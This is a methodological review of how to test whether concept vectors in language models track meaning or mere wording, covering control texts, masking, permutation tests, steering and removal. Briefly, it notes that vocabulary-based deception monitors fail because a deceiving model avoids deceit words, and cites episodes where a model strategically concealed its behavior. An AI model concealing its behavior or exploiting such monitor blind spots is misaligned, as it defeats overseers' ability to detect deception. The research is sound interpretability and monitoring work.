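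High accuracy on held-out stories can't show that a concept vector encodes meaning. The held-out stories come from the same generators and instructions as the stories used to build the vector, so they have the same vocabulary differences. A vector that captured only those differences would probably reach an AUROC of about 0.99. The activation-based vectors scored slightly higher, but they were also built from more stories, in several languages, so the advantage is hard to interpret.

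A more informative test used vectors built without any stories in one language to classify the stories in that language. The median AUROC was still 0.997 to 0.999. A classifier that counts English words would be useless on Mandarin stories, so the concept vectors don't depend on particular written words. They could still depend on vocabulary if the model computes similar activations for "sorry" and its Mandarin equivalent.

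For some concept pairs, words separate the poles much less well. The word-based AUROC was 0.719 for egoism against altruism and 0.834 for truthfulness against lying. The second score makes sense because a lie can use exactly the same words as a true statement. High accuracy from a concept vector would be much better evidence of meaning for these pairs than for admitting an error.

Egoism against altruism and truthfulness against lying are among the slowest 5% of pairs to stabilize in all three models. In general, the more similar the word frequencies of the two poles, the more stories the vector needed to stabilize, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.65. This may be because differences in vocabulary account for much of the stable direction in the faster pairs, or because stories that use similar words differ less in meaning.

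Scherbakov and colleagues tried to separate the effects of wording and meaning by masking words. For ten concept pairs, they took the 30 words most characteristic of each pole, replaced every occurrence with a neutral noun such as "thing" or "place", and rebuilt the vectors in Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original. The cosine was 0.91 for "universalism" and 0.78 for "utilitarian push", so about 39% of the new "utilitarian push" vector's squared length was perpendicular to the original. Masking 60 other words left every cosine at 0.98 or above.

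The paper concludes that most of the vectors capture the concept and not only its characteristic vocabulary. The test does show that most of them don't depend on a few dozen words, but the paper doesn't report how well the TF-IDF classifier separates the masked stories. If hundreds of less distinctive words still separate the poles, the rebuilt vectors could have relied on those words.

### What the embeddings already contain

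Hollowell ran a similar test on the emotion vectors by leaving out all of the model's layers. This control represents each token in the stories by its embedding, which is the same in every sentence, and keeps the rest of the method unchanged. The resulting vectors reflect which words the stories contain, but not how those words interact.

| | Embeddings only | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the first axis with human ratings of pleasantness | 0.48 | 0.72 |
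| Correlation of the second axis with human ratings of arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine between "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |

Much of the arrangement of the emotions therefore exists before the model does any processing. For pleasantness, the axis explains 23% of the variation in human ratings with embeddings alone and 52% at layer 31 (these are the squared correlations). A high cosine between vectors for similar emotions, or an ordering of the emotions from unpleasant to pleasant, is weak evidence that the model has understood the stories, because averages of word embeddings show the same patterns, though less strongly.

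For arousal, the explained share rises from 3% to 45%. Hollowell concludes that the network has to build its own representation of arousal. This is plausible, because tears and trembling hands can appear in stories about both panic and quiet grief. A reader can tell from such words that something is probably wrong, but needs the rest of the scene to judge how agitated the character is.

The embeddings may still contain information about arousal despite the low correlation, which concerns only their second-largest axis of variation. Arousal can lie along other axes. At layer 26, for example, the second axis alone had a correlation of 0.41 with arousal in absolute value, while the best combination of the second and third reached 0.71. Hollowell also cites earlier work that recovered human emotion ratings from static word embeddings, although arousal wasn't among their leading axes. With only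 45 rated emotions, the correlation of 0.18 also has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly −0.12 to 0.45. The safer conclusion is that context strengthens the pleasantness axis and makes arousal one of the main ways in which the emotion vectors differ.

### When words are good evidence

Words are legitimate evidence of meaning. Human readers also infer remorse from "sorry", and in ordinary writing they are usually right. People often apologize when they admit an error, so stories about admitting one contain apologies, and a vector unaffected by apologies would be worse at detecting the concept. Ait Hou and Hwa similarly concede that neurons that respond to a word in all its senses probably represent the word at a stage before the model has determined its meaning.

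A score that depends on shared words is misleading only when the wording doesn't reflect the meaning, as in the polite "I'm afraid", in denials, and in desperate messages that use none of the expected words.

The effect of conflicts between wording and meaning on a detector's score depends on how common they are in the texts. Suppose a detector that responds only to words ranks a pair of texts correctly whenever their wording agrees with their meaning and incorrectly whenever it conflicts. If wording and meaning agree in 98% of the pairs in a collection, the detector has an AUROC of 0.98. If they conflict in every pair, it has an AUROC of 0.

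A vector that relies on vocabulary may work well for sorting ordinary customer letters by mood, though a word counter might do the same job with less computation. A deception monitor can't rely on vocabulary alone, because a model that deceives a user has no reason to use words about deceit. Truthfulness and lying are also among the pairs of concepts that are hardest to tell apart by vocabulary.

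## Test texts that separate meaning from wording

Researchers need texts whose wording and meaning don't match to tell whether a vector detects fear or only words about fear. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) criticizes earlier studies of emotion in language models for relying on texts with explicit emotion words. A mechanism that seemed to detect grief in such texts might have detected only the word "devastated".

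The table gives one test text of each kind for an "afraid" vector and the result expected if the vector tracks the speaker's fear.

| Control | Example | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and word | "Someone is forcing the front door and I'm afraid." | High |
| Concept unnamed | "Someone is forcing the front door and my phone is almost dead." | High |
| Paraphrase | "A stranger is levering off the lock while I hide in the wardrobe." | High |
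| Another language | "Jemand bricht gerade die Haustür auf, und ich habe Angst." | High |
| Disjoint vocabulary | Any fearful text that avoids the words typical of the source stories | High |
| Other sense | "I'm afraid the kitchen closes at nine." | Low |
| Negation | "I'm not afraid of the dentist any more." | Low |
| Quotation | "The answer to six across was 'afraid'." | Low |
| Shuffled words | "Door afraid someone the and forcing I'm is front." | Well below the original |

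The researcher should pair each text with one that differs in either wording or meaning, and in as little else as possible. The researcher should also write down the expected results before computing any scores, and people who don't know the intended labels should check the texts. Of the 300 emotion stories that Hollowell checked by hand, 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. In one of the other two, a character meant to be perplexed seemed guilty. One such error matters much more in a test of twelve messages than in a set of 1,200 stories.

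### Emotions left unnamed

In this control, the researcher writes texts that express a concept without naming it, then checks whether each text's activations are more similar to that concept's vector than to the vectors for other concepts. If they are, the match doesn't depend on the concept's name, but the vector may still be detecting other words that usually accompany the concept.

Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors generally passed this test on the twelve messages. Good news raised the "happy" and "proud" scores, and loss or threat raised the "sad" and "afraid" scores. Messages about betrayal raised several emotion scores at once.

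The messages still contain words associated with their emotions. The "inspired" message contains "this motivation", the "calm" one contains "quiet afternoon", and the "guilty" one ends with "I feel terrible". None of the twelve contains any of the five output tokens that its own vector promotes most, so the test excludes the most obvious words. But a program with a list of related words could also match "eviction" to "desperate" and "passed away" to "sad".

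A stricter test would reuse the associated words in a message with a different meaning. In the "sad" message, the user's dog has died after fourteen years, and the user doesn't know what to do with the dog's things. The contrasting message could be "My dog passed his obedience test this morning after fourteen weeks together. I don't know what to do with all his certificates." If the "sad" score stays high, it probably reflects the mention of a dog, the word "passed" or the user's uncertainty.

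The "loving" vector may have been active on all twelve messages because the model was about to write a caring reply, or because the vector has a positive offset on any message in this format. Scoring plain requests, such as one for the capital of Peru, would show which explanation is right. If "loving" is just as high on those requests, the offset explains the result.

Two researchers have repeated the test on open models, with different results. Hong got 9 matches out of 12 in Llama 3.1 8B. Luck can't plausibly explain this, because randomly shuffled labels would give nine or more matches about one time in a million. But a vector that only detects associated words could also beat chance. In an earlier attempt, Hong used only 30 emotions, 10 topics and 5 stories per topic, and got 6 matches. A vector can therefore fail this test because it was built from too few stories, even if the model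 represents the emotion.

Hollowell got no matches in Gemma 2 27B. The vectors had large offsets, so those with the highest offsets could outrank the right one on every message. When Hollowell subtracted each vector's average over the twelve messages, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 for all twelve. Hollowell introduced this correction only after the strict test had failed, and treats the result as a clue instead of a finding. That seems right, since ranking in the top 15 is also much easier than ranking first. A test on new messages, with the scoring rule fixed in advance, would show whether the correction works.

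Hollowell's test also differed from the original in two ways that could have weakened the match. Hollowell used a base model, Gemma 2 27B, and measured at the last token of the user's message instead of at the colon before the reply.

### Changing only a number

Sofroniew and colleagues' second test uses almost no words associated with the concept. They wrote templates such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only the number. The "afraid" score rose with the dose, and the surrounding words can't explain the increase because they stayed the same.

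They conclude from the two tests that the vectors track the meaning of the prompt rather than "surface-level lexical or numerical patterns". The templates are good evidence against the lexical explanation. The Tylenol template alone is weaker evidence against the numerical one, because the "afraid" score might rise with any larger number. Several further templates would separate the dose from the digits:

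- "I have {X} days left to pay the rent" makes a larger number better news, so the "afraid" score should fall.
- "I just took 8,000 micrograms of tylenol" keeps the large number but describes a harmless 8 mg.
- "I just took 8 grams of tylenol" uses a small number for the same dose as 8,000 mg, so the two should score alike.
- "I just wrote 8,000 words about my back pain" has a large number that poses no danger.

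The shape of the curve can also help show whether a vector tracks danger or only the size of the number. The usual adult maximum for Tylenol is 4,000 mg a day, so the similarity with a vector that tracks danger should change little between 500 and 1,000 mg and rise around 4,000 mg. The size of the number alone gives no reason to expect a bend there.

Hong used six templates and four emotions (afraid, happy, sad and calm), which gives 24 trends. In the Tylenol template, the doses ran from 500 to 8,000 mg. Of the 24 trends, 19 went in the expected direction, and 20 had a rank correlation with the number in the template above 0.7 in absolute value, so at least one strong trend went the wrong way. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of a change, so a steady rise from 0.010 to 0.012 would count as a perfect trend.

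The 24 trends aren't independent, because a template that raises "afraid" will usually lower "calm". The 0.3% chance of getting 19 or more correct directions from 24 independent coin flips therefore doesn't apply. If each template counts as one coin flip, even six correct results out of six would have a probability of 1 in 64. The total of 19 also doesn't rule out the possibility that the vectors respond to number size. The five wrong directions could include all four emotions in a template where a larger number is better news, which is where a vector that responds to number size would fail.

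Overall, the number test supports Sofroniew and colleagues' claim better than the twelve messages do. The most convincing part of that test would be a template in which the score falls as the number rises.

### The word without the concept

To test whether a word alone raises the score, the researcher uses texts that contain the word in another sense, negate it or quote it. If these texts score low compared with ordinary uses of the word, the vector isn't simply detecting the word. This doesn't show that the score would rise for the concept without the word, so the researcher also needs texts that express the concept without naming it.

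Negation is the hardest of the three to interpret. "I'm not afraid of the dentist any more" is still about fear, although the speaker isn't afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues describe their vectors as encoding the broad concept of an emotion, including references to others who feel it. By that description, a fairly high score for the dentist sentence is a failure only if the researcher wants to claim that the user is afraid. A quotation such as the crossword answer is a clearer test because nobody in it feels, remembers or denies any fear.

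The position of the measurement also matters. At the word "afraid" in "I'm afraid the kitchen closes at nine", the model hasn't processed the rest of the sentence, so a high score there is reasonable. The researcher should measure after the end of the sentence, when the activation can reflect the right sense. An average over the whole sentence may stay high because it includes the ambiguous token.

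Natural text offers some evidence that emotion vectors aren't simple word detectors. Hollowell took the 20 documents with the highest activation for each of 171 emotions, 3,420 in all. The emotion word occurred in only 148 of them, and it was the token with the highest activation in 9 of those.

But Hollowell also found that other features of the texts could produce high scores. The vectors for sixteen fear-related emotions often scored highest on the same passages, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20 passages. Hollowell describes the group as acting like a single detector of a racing heart. The controls should therefore include physical symptoms not caused by fear, such as "My heart was pounding as I crossed the finish line". A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised", so a text can score high without containing the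 word or expressing the emotion.

If the bare word does raise the score, the researcher can try to remove its contribution. Ait Hou and Hwa took 62 words and subtracted the average activation on each word's synonyms from the average activation on the word itself. Each difference should mostly reflect the word's form, since the meanings are similar. They ran a principal component analysis on the differences and removed the leading directions from the activations of GPT-2 and Pythia-1B. Before the removal, activations were more similar for the same word in two senses than for two synonyms. Removing 20 directions, at most 1% of the dimensions, reduced this gap by 37% to 51%, and removing 50 made the synonyms more similar.

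The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems unless it also holds for words that were not used to find the directions. The 62 differences span at most 62 dimensions, so removing 50 directions takes out most of what distinguishes those words from their synonyms. For a concept score, the researcher would remove the same directions and rerun all the control texts, because the removal might also weaken the response to the unnamed concept.

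### Paraphrases and translations

In a paraphrase test, the researcher writes several versions of each text with the same meaning but few shared content words, then compares the spread of their scores with the gap between fearful and calm texts. If five versions of the break-in message score from 0.28 to 0.32 while calm messages average 0.12, the score hardly depends on the choice of words. If the five versions range from 0.14 to 0.32, the score depends on wording almost as much as on meaning. Similar scores rule out dependence on one particular phrase, but the score could still depend on topics that all the versions mention, such as doors, locks and hiding.

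The researcher should also vary who writes the texts. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) built emotion vectors in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using each model's stories in both models. The paper then measured how strongly the second-largest axis of variation among the vectors correlated with human ratings of arousal. With Apertus's stories, the highest correlation at any layer was 0.17 in one model and 0.21 in the other. With Gemma's stories, it was 0.45 and 0.41. The difference appeared in both models, so it probably came from the stories.

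They suggest that Gemma's stories may contain more cues to arousal. With only nine stories per emotion, the two sets might also differ by chance, and this would affect both models because they read the same stories. The same problem can occur in test texts as well as in source stories like these. If a weak writer produces all the fearful messages, the messages may express so little fear that a good vector appears to fail.

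Translation changes nearly all the written words and separates senses that share a word in English. For example, "I'm afraid the kitchen closes at nine" can be translated into German as "Die Küche schließt leider um neun", which contains no word for fear. If the English sentence scores well above the German one on a fear vector, and a neutral sentence scores the same in both languages, the word "afraid" is probably responsible for the difference.

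The comparison with a neutral sentence is necessary because a text's language can affect the measurement. Scherbakov and colleagues compared the difference between concept and opposite stories in Mandarin with the same difference in the other four languages. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the two differed by a vector 9% to 12% as long as the concept vector. This vector is short, but at layer 18 it identified the Mandarin story pairs with a median AUROC of 0.942. The separation was already present in the embeddings, so at least part of it comes from the tokens.

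Some of their concept vectors also promote words in languages that none of the source stories used. The "cooperation" vector in Qwen3-8B, for example, raises the probability of the Korean word for "together" and a Japanese word for "mutually". Altogether, 376 of the 1,036 vectors promote a token in a script absent from the stories, and 144 of these promote tokens specific to the concept. Like the tests on held-out languages, this is evidence against dependence on spelling, but not against dependence on vocabulary.

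### Texts that share no words with the source

A paraphrase that avoids another test text's words may still share words with the stories used to build the vector. Researchers can rule this out by using only test texts that share no words with those stories. This is impractical when the vector was built from more than a thousand stories, because they will contain most common words. Researchers can instead keep the test texts free of the few hundred words whose frequency differs most between the concept stories and the contrast stories.

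Testing on texts from a second source is a practical substitute. Khan and colleagues built emotion vectors from the labeled dataset GoEmotions, then tested each layer on held-out examples from it and on a second dataset, EmpatheticDialogues. They ranked layers by the lower of the two results, so a layer couldn't rank first just by fitting the vocabulary of the first dataset.

In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) separated meaning from wording completely by using lists of words. They gave lists of four items from one category, such as sports or birds, to five base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each list, they took the last item's activation after the other three items and subtracted its activation without any context. They then subtracted the average of these differences over many lists. The remainder,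 which they call a context displacement vector, reflects what that particular context added to the item.

Another comparison used lists that had no items in common. In all five models, two lists from the same category had more similar displacement vectors than two lists from different categories. The lists shared no tokens, so shared tokens can't explain the result.

Related vocabulary can still explain much of the similarity between texts that share no words. "Tennis, hockey" and "golf, rugby" have no tokens in common, but the embeddings of all four words are probably similar. Lepori and colleagues used one fixed linear transformation to predict each displacement vector from the average embedding of the four items. On new lists, the predictions reached more than 80% of the best achievable cosine at most layers. The models therefore add category information that the last item alone wouldn't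 give, but most of it can be recovered from the separate words.

The study also compares displacement vectors with one another, so it doesn't show that a raw activation, which still contains the last item itself, would have a high cosine with a concept vector. The subtraction could still be useful for concept scores. A researcher could take the activation at "afraid" in a sentence, subtract the activation at "afraid" on its own, and score what remains. Since the model processes text from left to right, this would capture only the effect of the words before "afraid".

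### Shuffled words

Shuffling the words of a text keeps its vocabulary but destroys its grammar. For this control, the researcher scores each fearful and calm text, then several random reorderings of each. Suppose the fearful texts average 0.30 and the calm ones 0.12, and after shuffling they average 0.25 and 0.13. The gap falls from 0.18 to 0.12, so two thirds of it doesn't depend on word order.

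Shuffling a text's words cannot prove whether the vector detects words or meaning. The gap may survive even if the vector detects meaning, because a reader can still guess the meaning of "door afraid someone forcing". It may also disappear when the vector detects only words, since shuffled text is unlike almost anything in the model's training data and order affects activations even when the meaning stays the same. Lepori and colleagues shuffled the items in their lists, which leaves the category unchanged, and found that the displacement vectors before and after shuffling had an average cosine of at most about 0.6.

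Reordering the words into another grammatical sentence is a better test. "The capital of France is Paris, not Rome" and "The capital of France is Rome, not Paris" contain the same words, but only the first is true. If a vector for truthfulness separates many such pairs, vocabulary can't explain the result. The equivalent pair for fear is "The boy is afraid of the dog" and "The dog is afraid of the boy", but both sentences describe fear, so this pair tests whose fear the score reflects.

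### Masking words in the source stories

Scherbakov and colleagues changed the source stories instead of the test texts. When they masked the 30 most distinctive words of each pole, eight of their ten vectors stayed almost unchanged. The main exception was the "utilitarian push" vector.

Masking did not change the directions most for the concept pairs that are easiest to separate by vocabulary, as would be expected if distinctive words determined the direction. For three pairs, a word-only classifier had a rounded AUROC of 1.00, and their cosines after masking were 0.94 to 0.96. "Self-preservation", with a word-only AUROC of 0.62, also had a cosine of 0.96. This supports the view that the vectors capture more than vocabulary, but ten pairs is a small sample. The 60 masked words may also be a smaller share of all the words that differ in pairs that are very easy to separate.

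The test may also fail to remove all of a word's contribution from the rebuilt vector. In "I'm so sorry, I should have told you", replacing "sorry" with "place" leaves enough context for the model to infer an apology, so the rebuilt vector may still include much of what "sorry" contributed. This partly supports the vectors, because the contribution would remain only if the model had inferred the sentence's meaning.

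Scherbakov and colleagues offer supporting evidence from a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, where the feed-forward step cancels about 33% of a small change along the directions of distinctive words, 34% along random directions, and 19% along concept vectors. The model therefore seems to treat the directions of distinctive words like any others along which activations vary little, rather than discarding wording in particular.

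The masking test checks the vector's direction, not the score of a new text. Suppose a text scores 0.30 on the original vector, and the rebuilt vector has a cosine of 0.96 with the original. The text's score on the rebuilt vector is most likely close to 0.29, but it could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.56. It could be much lower if the text matched the original vector mostly through the component that masking removed. Scherbakov and colleagues also note that detections in natural text often occur near related words. For example, the "admitting error" vector tends to respond at apologies.

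To test the score itself, a researcher would replace words in the new text and keep the vector unchanged. The researcher would replace "sorry" and similar words in one copy of a message that admits an error, replace an equal number of other words in a second copy, and compare how much each copy's score falls. If both scores fall by 0.02, the distinctive words don't matter much. If the first falls by 0.15 and the second still falls by 0.02, the score depends on those words, even if the direction was stable.

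### Control tasks

A classifier trained on a model's activations can score well by learning facts that the model doesn't represent. Khan and colleagues cite control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, as a way to separate what the model encodes from what the classifier learns for itself. If the classifier's real task is to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task gives each word a random label, the same one wherever it occurs. "Table" might always be type 3 and "run" always type 1. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so any accuracy above chance comes from the classifier memorizing each word's label. If the classifier reaches 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, its selectivity is the difference, 5 percentage points.

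Researchers compute a difference-in-means vector without using the test texts, so it can't be overfitted to their labels. Overfitting to those labels is a concern only if the researchers have fitted something else to the test texts, such as a cutoff, the choice of layer or a classifier on top of the scores.

A researcher can test how well the method separates texts by wording alone by building a vector for an arbitrary "concept" that consists only of words. The researcher picks two random lists of 30 words, matched in frequency to the distinctive words of the real concept's two poles, and inserts one list into each of two collections of otherwise similar stories. The usual recipe then produces a vector from these collections. If this vector separates new texts containing the two lists with an AUROC of 0.95, an AUROC of 0.97 for a real concept is weak evidence of meaning. Vectors built from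 shuffled labels can't provide this comparison, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the words.

### A worked example with four kinds of text

The most informative design combines two of these controls and varies the concept and the word independently. Each set contains four texts about the same setting:

- Concept and word: "I'm afraid of the man at the kitchen door."
- Concept only: "The man at the kitchen door has a knife and I can't get out."
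- Word only: "I'm afraid the kitchen door closes at nine."
- Neither: "The kitchen door closes at nine."

Suppose many such sets give these average scores on the "afraid" vector (the numbers are invented):

| | Word present | Word absent | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker afraid | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Speaker not afraid | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Effect of the meaning | 0.07 | 0.12 | |

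Averaging each pair of differences gives a meaning effect of 0.095 and a word effect of 0.125. Fear raises the average score whether or not the word "afraid" is present, so the score depends partly on meaning, but the word raises it more than the meaning does.

No cutoff solves this problem. A cutoff low enough to accept the average text with unnamed fear, which scores 0.24, also accepts the average polite apology, which scores 0.27. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, a cutoff of 0.20 accepts 79% of the texts with unnamed fear, 92% of the texts with the bare word, and only about 5% of the texts with neither.

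An ordinary benchmark would miss the problem. The AUROC is 0.999 when all the fearful texts contain the word "fear" and none of the other texts do. It drops to 0.34, which is worse than guessing, when the fearful texts don't use the word and the other texts use it without expressing fear.

A permutation test shows whether the meaning effect could be due to chance. The researcher computes the effect separately for each set of four texts. Suppose eight sets give 0.15, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.11, 0.10, 0.08 and −0.04, which average 0.095. If meaning made no difference, we could swap the "afraid" and "not afraid" labels within any set, which reverses the sign of its effect. Only two of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose the signs give an average of at least 0.095: the observed one and the one that also makes the last effect positive. The probability of an average at least this high by chance is therefore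 2/256, or about 0.8%.

The test needs at least five sets for this probability to fall below 5%, since with four, the lowest possible value is 1 in 16. The researcher should swap labels for whole sets, because the four texts in a set share a setting and aren't independent. Treating every text or token as a separate observation would make the result look more certain than it is.

The next step is to score the same texts on other concept vectors, using standardized scores. The meaning effect should be clearly larger on the "afraid" vector than on "sad" or "angry". Keeman treats detecting whether a text is emotional and detecting which emotion it expresses as separable abilities, and a vector's score could reflect only whether the text is emotional.

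All these controls could succeed even if the vector tracked danger instead of fear, in line with Peiris's suggestion that emotion vectors may represent situations. The four texts above can't test it, because the fearful ones describe a threat and the others don't. A second design would vary the situation and the emotion independently:

- Danger without fear: "The man at the kitchen door has a knife, and after twenty years in the police I feel perfectly calm."
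- Fear without danger: "The house is locked and empty, and I still can't stop shaking."

If the first scores higher, the vector probably tracks the situation. Peiris proposes a different check, comparing the emotion vectors with features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many components without labels chosen in advance. Running both on episodes in which Claude Mythos Preview strategically concealed its behavior would show whether emotions or features of the situation explain the episodes better. This check requires access to Anthropic's model, but researchers can run the written texts on any open model.

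Suppose the vector in the worked example passes the permutation test, fear affects its score clearly more than it affects the other vectors' scores, and texts with the word "afraid" but no fear score higher on average than texts with fear but not the word. The score then reflects both the speaker's fear and the word, and the word has the larger effect. A researcher could use the score to compare texts that all contain the word, or texts that all lack it, because fear raises the average score in both groups. A single high score wouldn't show that the speaker is afraid. If the score triggered an alarm and someone gradually lowered the cutoff, the average apology from a waiter would set it off before the average message from someone trapped with an intruder.

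## Testing whether the model uses what the score detects

A score can respond to meaning in every control text and still measure something that doesn't affect the model's output. For example, a toy model might represent fear in two numbers of its activation, but use only the first in its later layers. A concept vector along the second number would detect fear perfectly, but changing that number would never change a reply.

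To test whether the model uses the direction of the concept vector, researchers change the activation itself and observe the output. Steering adds the concept vector to the activation, and removal subtracts the activation's component along that vector. If the output changes in the expected way, that is evidence that the model uses the direction. Control texts can't show this, because changing the text can change both the score and the output without one causing the other.

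### Steering and its strength

Write *v̂* for the concept vector scaled to length 1 and *n̄* for the average length of activations at the layer. Steering replaces the activation *h* with

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

where α is the strength. The factor *n̄* is needed because typical lengths differ enormously between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report about 10 for Llama-3.1-8B, 40 for Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 for Gemma-3-12B. Adding a vector of length 5 would transform an activation in Llama and hardly affect one in Gemma.

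If an activation has typical length and starts at right angles to the concept vector, steering at strength α gives it a score of α/√(1 + α²), so strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 give scores of 0.10, 0.24 and 0.45. The emotional messages in Sonnet 4.5 had scores plotted between −0.10 and 0.10, so steering at 0.5 adds several times as much of the concept vector as those messages produced. An effect at that strength doesn't show that the model responds to the small amounts found in ordinary text.

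### Removal

Removal sets the activation's projection to a fixed value *m*:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{v} - m)\,\hat{v}$$

The simplest choice is *m* = 0, but it can disturb the activations for texts that don't contain the concept. In the earlier constructed example, the projection was 3 for a neutral text and 4 for a concept text. Setting both projections to zero changes the neutral text's activations almost as much as the concept text's. Setting *m* to the neutral average of 3 leaves the neutral text's activations unchanged and removes only the 1 that the concept added.

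If removing the component along the concept vector doesn't change the output, the model may not use the concept, or it may also represent the concept along other directions. The small losses of accuracy that Khan and colleagues found after removing emotion directions fit both explanations. If the output does change, the researcher still has to rule out general damage as the cause. Removing the component along an ordinary random direction is a poor control for this. In 4,096 dimensions, an activation of length 10 typically extends only about 0.16 along a random direction, so removing that component barely changes the activation. The control needs to change the activation by as much as removing the concept component did.

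Removal has one advantage over steering for interpreting a particular score, because it tests the effect of the amount of the concept vector that was present in the text. For example, a researcher can reduce the eviction message's "desperate" projection to the neutral average and see whether the probabilities of the next words change.

### The preference experiment

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion vectors affect what Sonnet 4.5 chooses. They wrote 64 activities in eight categories, ranging from helpful to unsafe, and asked the model which of two activities, A or B, it would prefer, for all 4,032 ordered pairs. They started the reply with an opening bracket and compared the model's logits for "A" and "B". From these choices they calculated an Elo score, a rating used to rank chess players, for each activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465,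 formatting data into tables and spreadsheets scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

The researchers then asked the model separately how it would feel about each activity and measured activation on the emotion vectors at the words describing it. Activity ratings correlated at 0.71 with activation on "blissful" and at −0.74 with activation on "hostile". These correlations alone don't show that the model uses either vector, because the vectors could be responding to pleasant and unpleasant subject matter while something else determines the model's choice.

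For the steering test, the researchers split the activities into two halves. They added an emotion vector at strength 0.5 to the tokens of one half, left the other half unchanged and repeated the comparisons. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

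The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors, chosen to include both positive and negative correlations with preference. A vector's steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the original correlation between its activation and the ratings, so adding a vector that was more active on preferred activities generally made an activity more attractive. General damage to the model can't easily explain this, because vectors added at the same strength moved the ratings in opposite directions. The wording of the activities also stayed the same, so the effect must come from the added vector.

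The experiment doesn't show how much the vectors matter at the strengths they normally have in the model. Sofroniew and colleagues plotted "blissful" scores for the activities on an axis from −0.02 to 0.04. If the steering effect were proportional to strength, that range would account for only about 25 Elo points, while the best and worst of the three activities above are 1,882 points apart. This suggests that "blissful" on its own explains little of the model's ranking, though the estimate is rough because the effect may level off at high strengths and many emotion vectors vary together.

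The experiment also gives little evidence about individual emotions. The emotion vectors differ most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant. If that axis alone influenced the choices, a vector's component along it would determine both its correlation with preference and its steering effect, so the two would still agree across the 35 vectors. A researcher could test this by removing the pleasantness axis from all the vectors and steering with what remains.

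Even a specific effect wouldn't show what a high score means in a particular text. Adding "blissful" to the description of a spreadsheet task makes the model choose the task more often. A different description could score high without steering because it expresses bliss, describes something the model is inclined to approve of, or shares vocabulary with the blissful stories. The control texts are still needed to distinguish between these explanations.

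### The best detector and the best steering direction

Using steering to test a score assumes that a direction that detects a concept well should also steer the model well. Sadeghi and Becker tested this assumption for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. Their truthfulness data were true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and their sentiment data were 2,000 Yelp reviews. They worked mainly at one layer in each model, a little under halfway through.

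Earlier studies had compared a trained detector with the difference-in-means vector. Sadeghi and Becker built a whole series of directions between the two. If *d* is the difference-in-means vector and Σ is the covariance of the activations among texts with the same label, each direction is

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} d$$

For very large λ, the formula gives the difference-in-means vector. As λ falls, it gives less weight to directions along which texts with the same label vary a lot, which usually makes the two labels easier to separate. The same direction serves for both detection and steering. Each text's score was the projection of its last token's activation onto this direction, and detection was measured by AUROC.

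Stronger steering has larger side effects, so a direction could appear to steer well only because it disturbed the model more. To control for this, they measured how much steering along each direction changed the next-word probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They then compared the steering effects of all directions at the same average divergence. Using the same strength for every model wouldn't have been fair either. A strength of 0.1 disturbed Gemma so much that they used 0.01 instead.

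In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that detected best differed from the one that steered best. Detection peaked at an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, where λ was close to the average variance per dimension, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference-in-means vector. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance, much closer to difference-in-means. The gap was larger than the sampling error in all six cases. In a coarser comparison across ten layers per model, the same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations.

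For truthfulness, directions near the best detector steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference-in-means vector. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as difference-in-means, and a direction between them did 27% to 56% better. This gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen when detection and steering used the same kind of text, but the best detector and the best steering direction still differed in all six combinations.

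A calculation with two numbers per activation shows how this can happen. Suppose texts with the concept average 1 higher on both numbers. Among texts with the same label, the first number has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second a standard deviation of 5, perhaps because it also varies with the topic. If the variation follows a bell curve, the two directions compare as follows:

| Direction | AUROC | Change in the second number from a push of length 1 |
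|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, (1, 1) | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Best detector, (1, 0.01) | 0.92 | 0.01 |

If the model's reply depends only on the second number, steering with the best detecting direction hardly changes the reply, while a direction that is close to useless for detection steers it well. In the real models, the detecting directions had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference-in-means vector, which explains much of their weak steering on truthfulness in Llama and Qwen.

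Successful steering doesn't validate a score, because steering with a vector can succeed even when the vector's score ranks texts little better than chance. Scores from Gemma's difference-in-means vectors had AUROCs of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. Yet steering with the truthfulness vector multiplied the ratio of the true answer's probability to that of the most likely false answer by about 1.75, and steering with the sentiment vector roughly doubled the odds of a positive word over a negative one.

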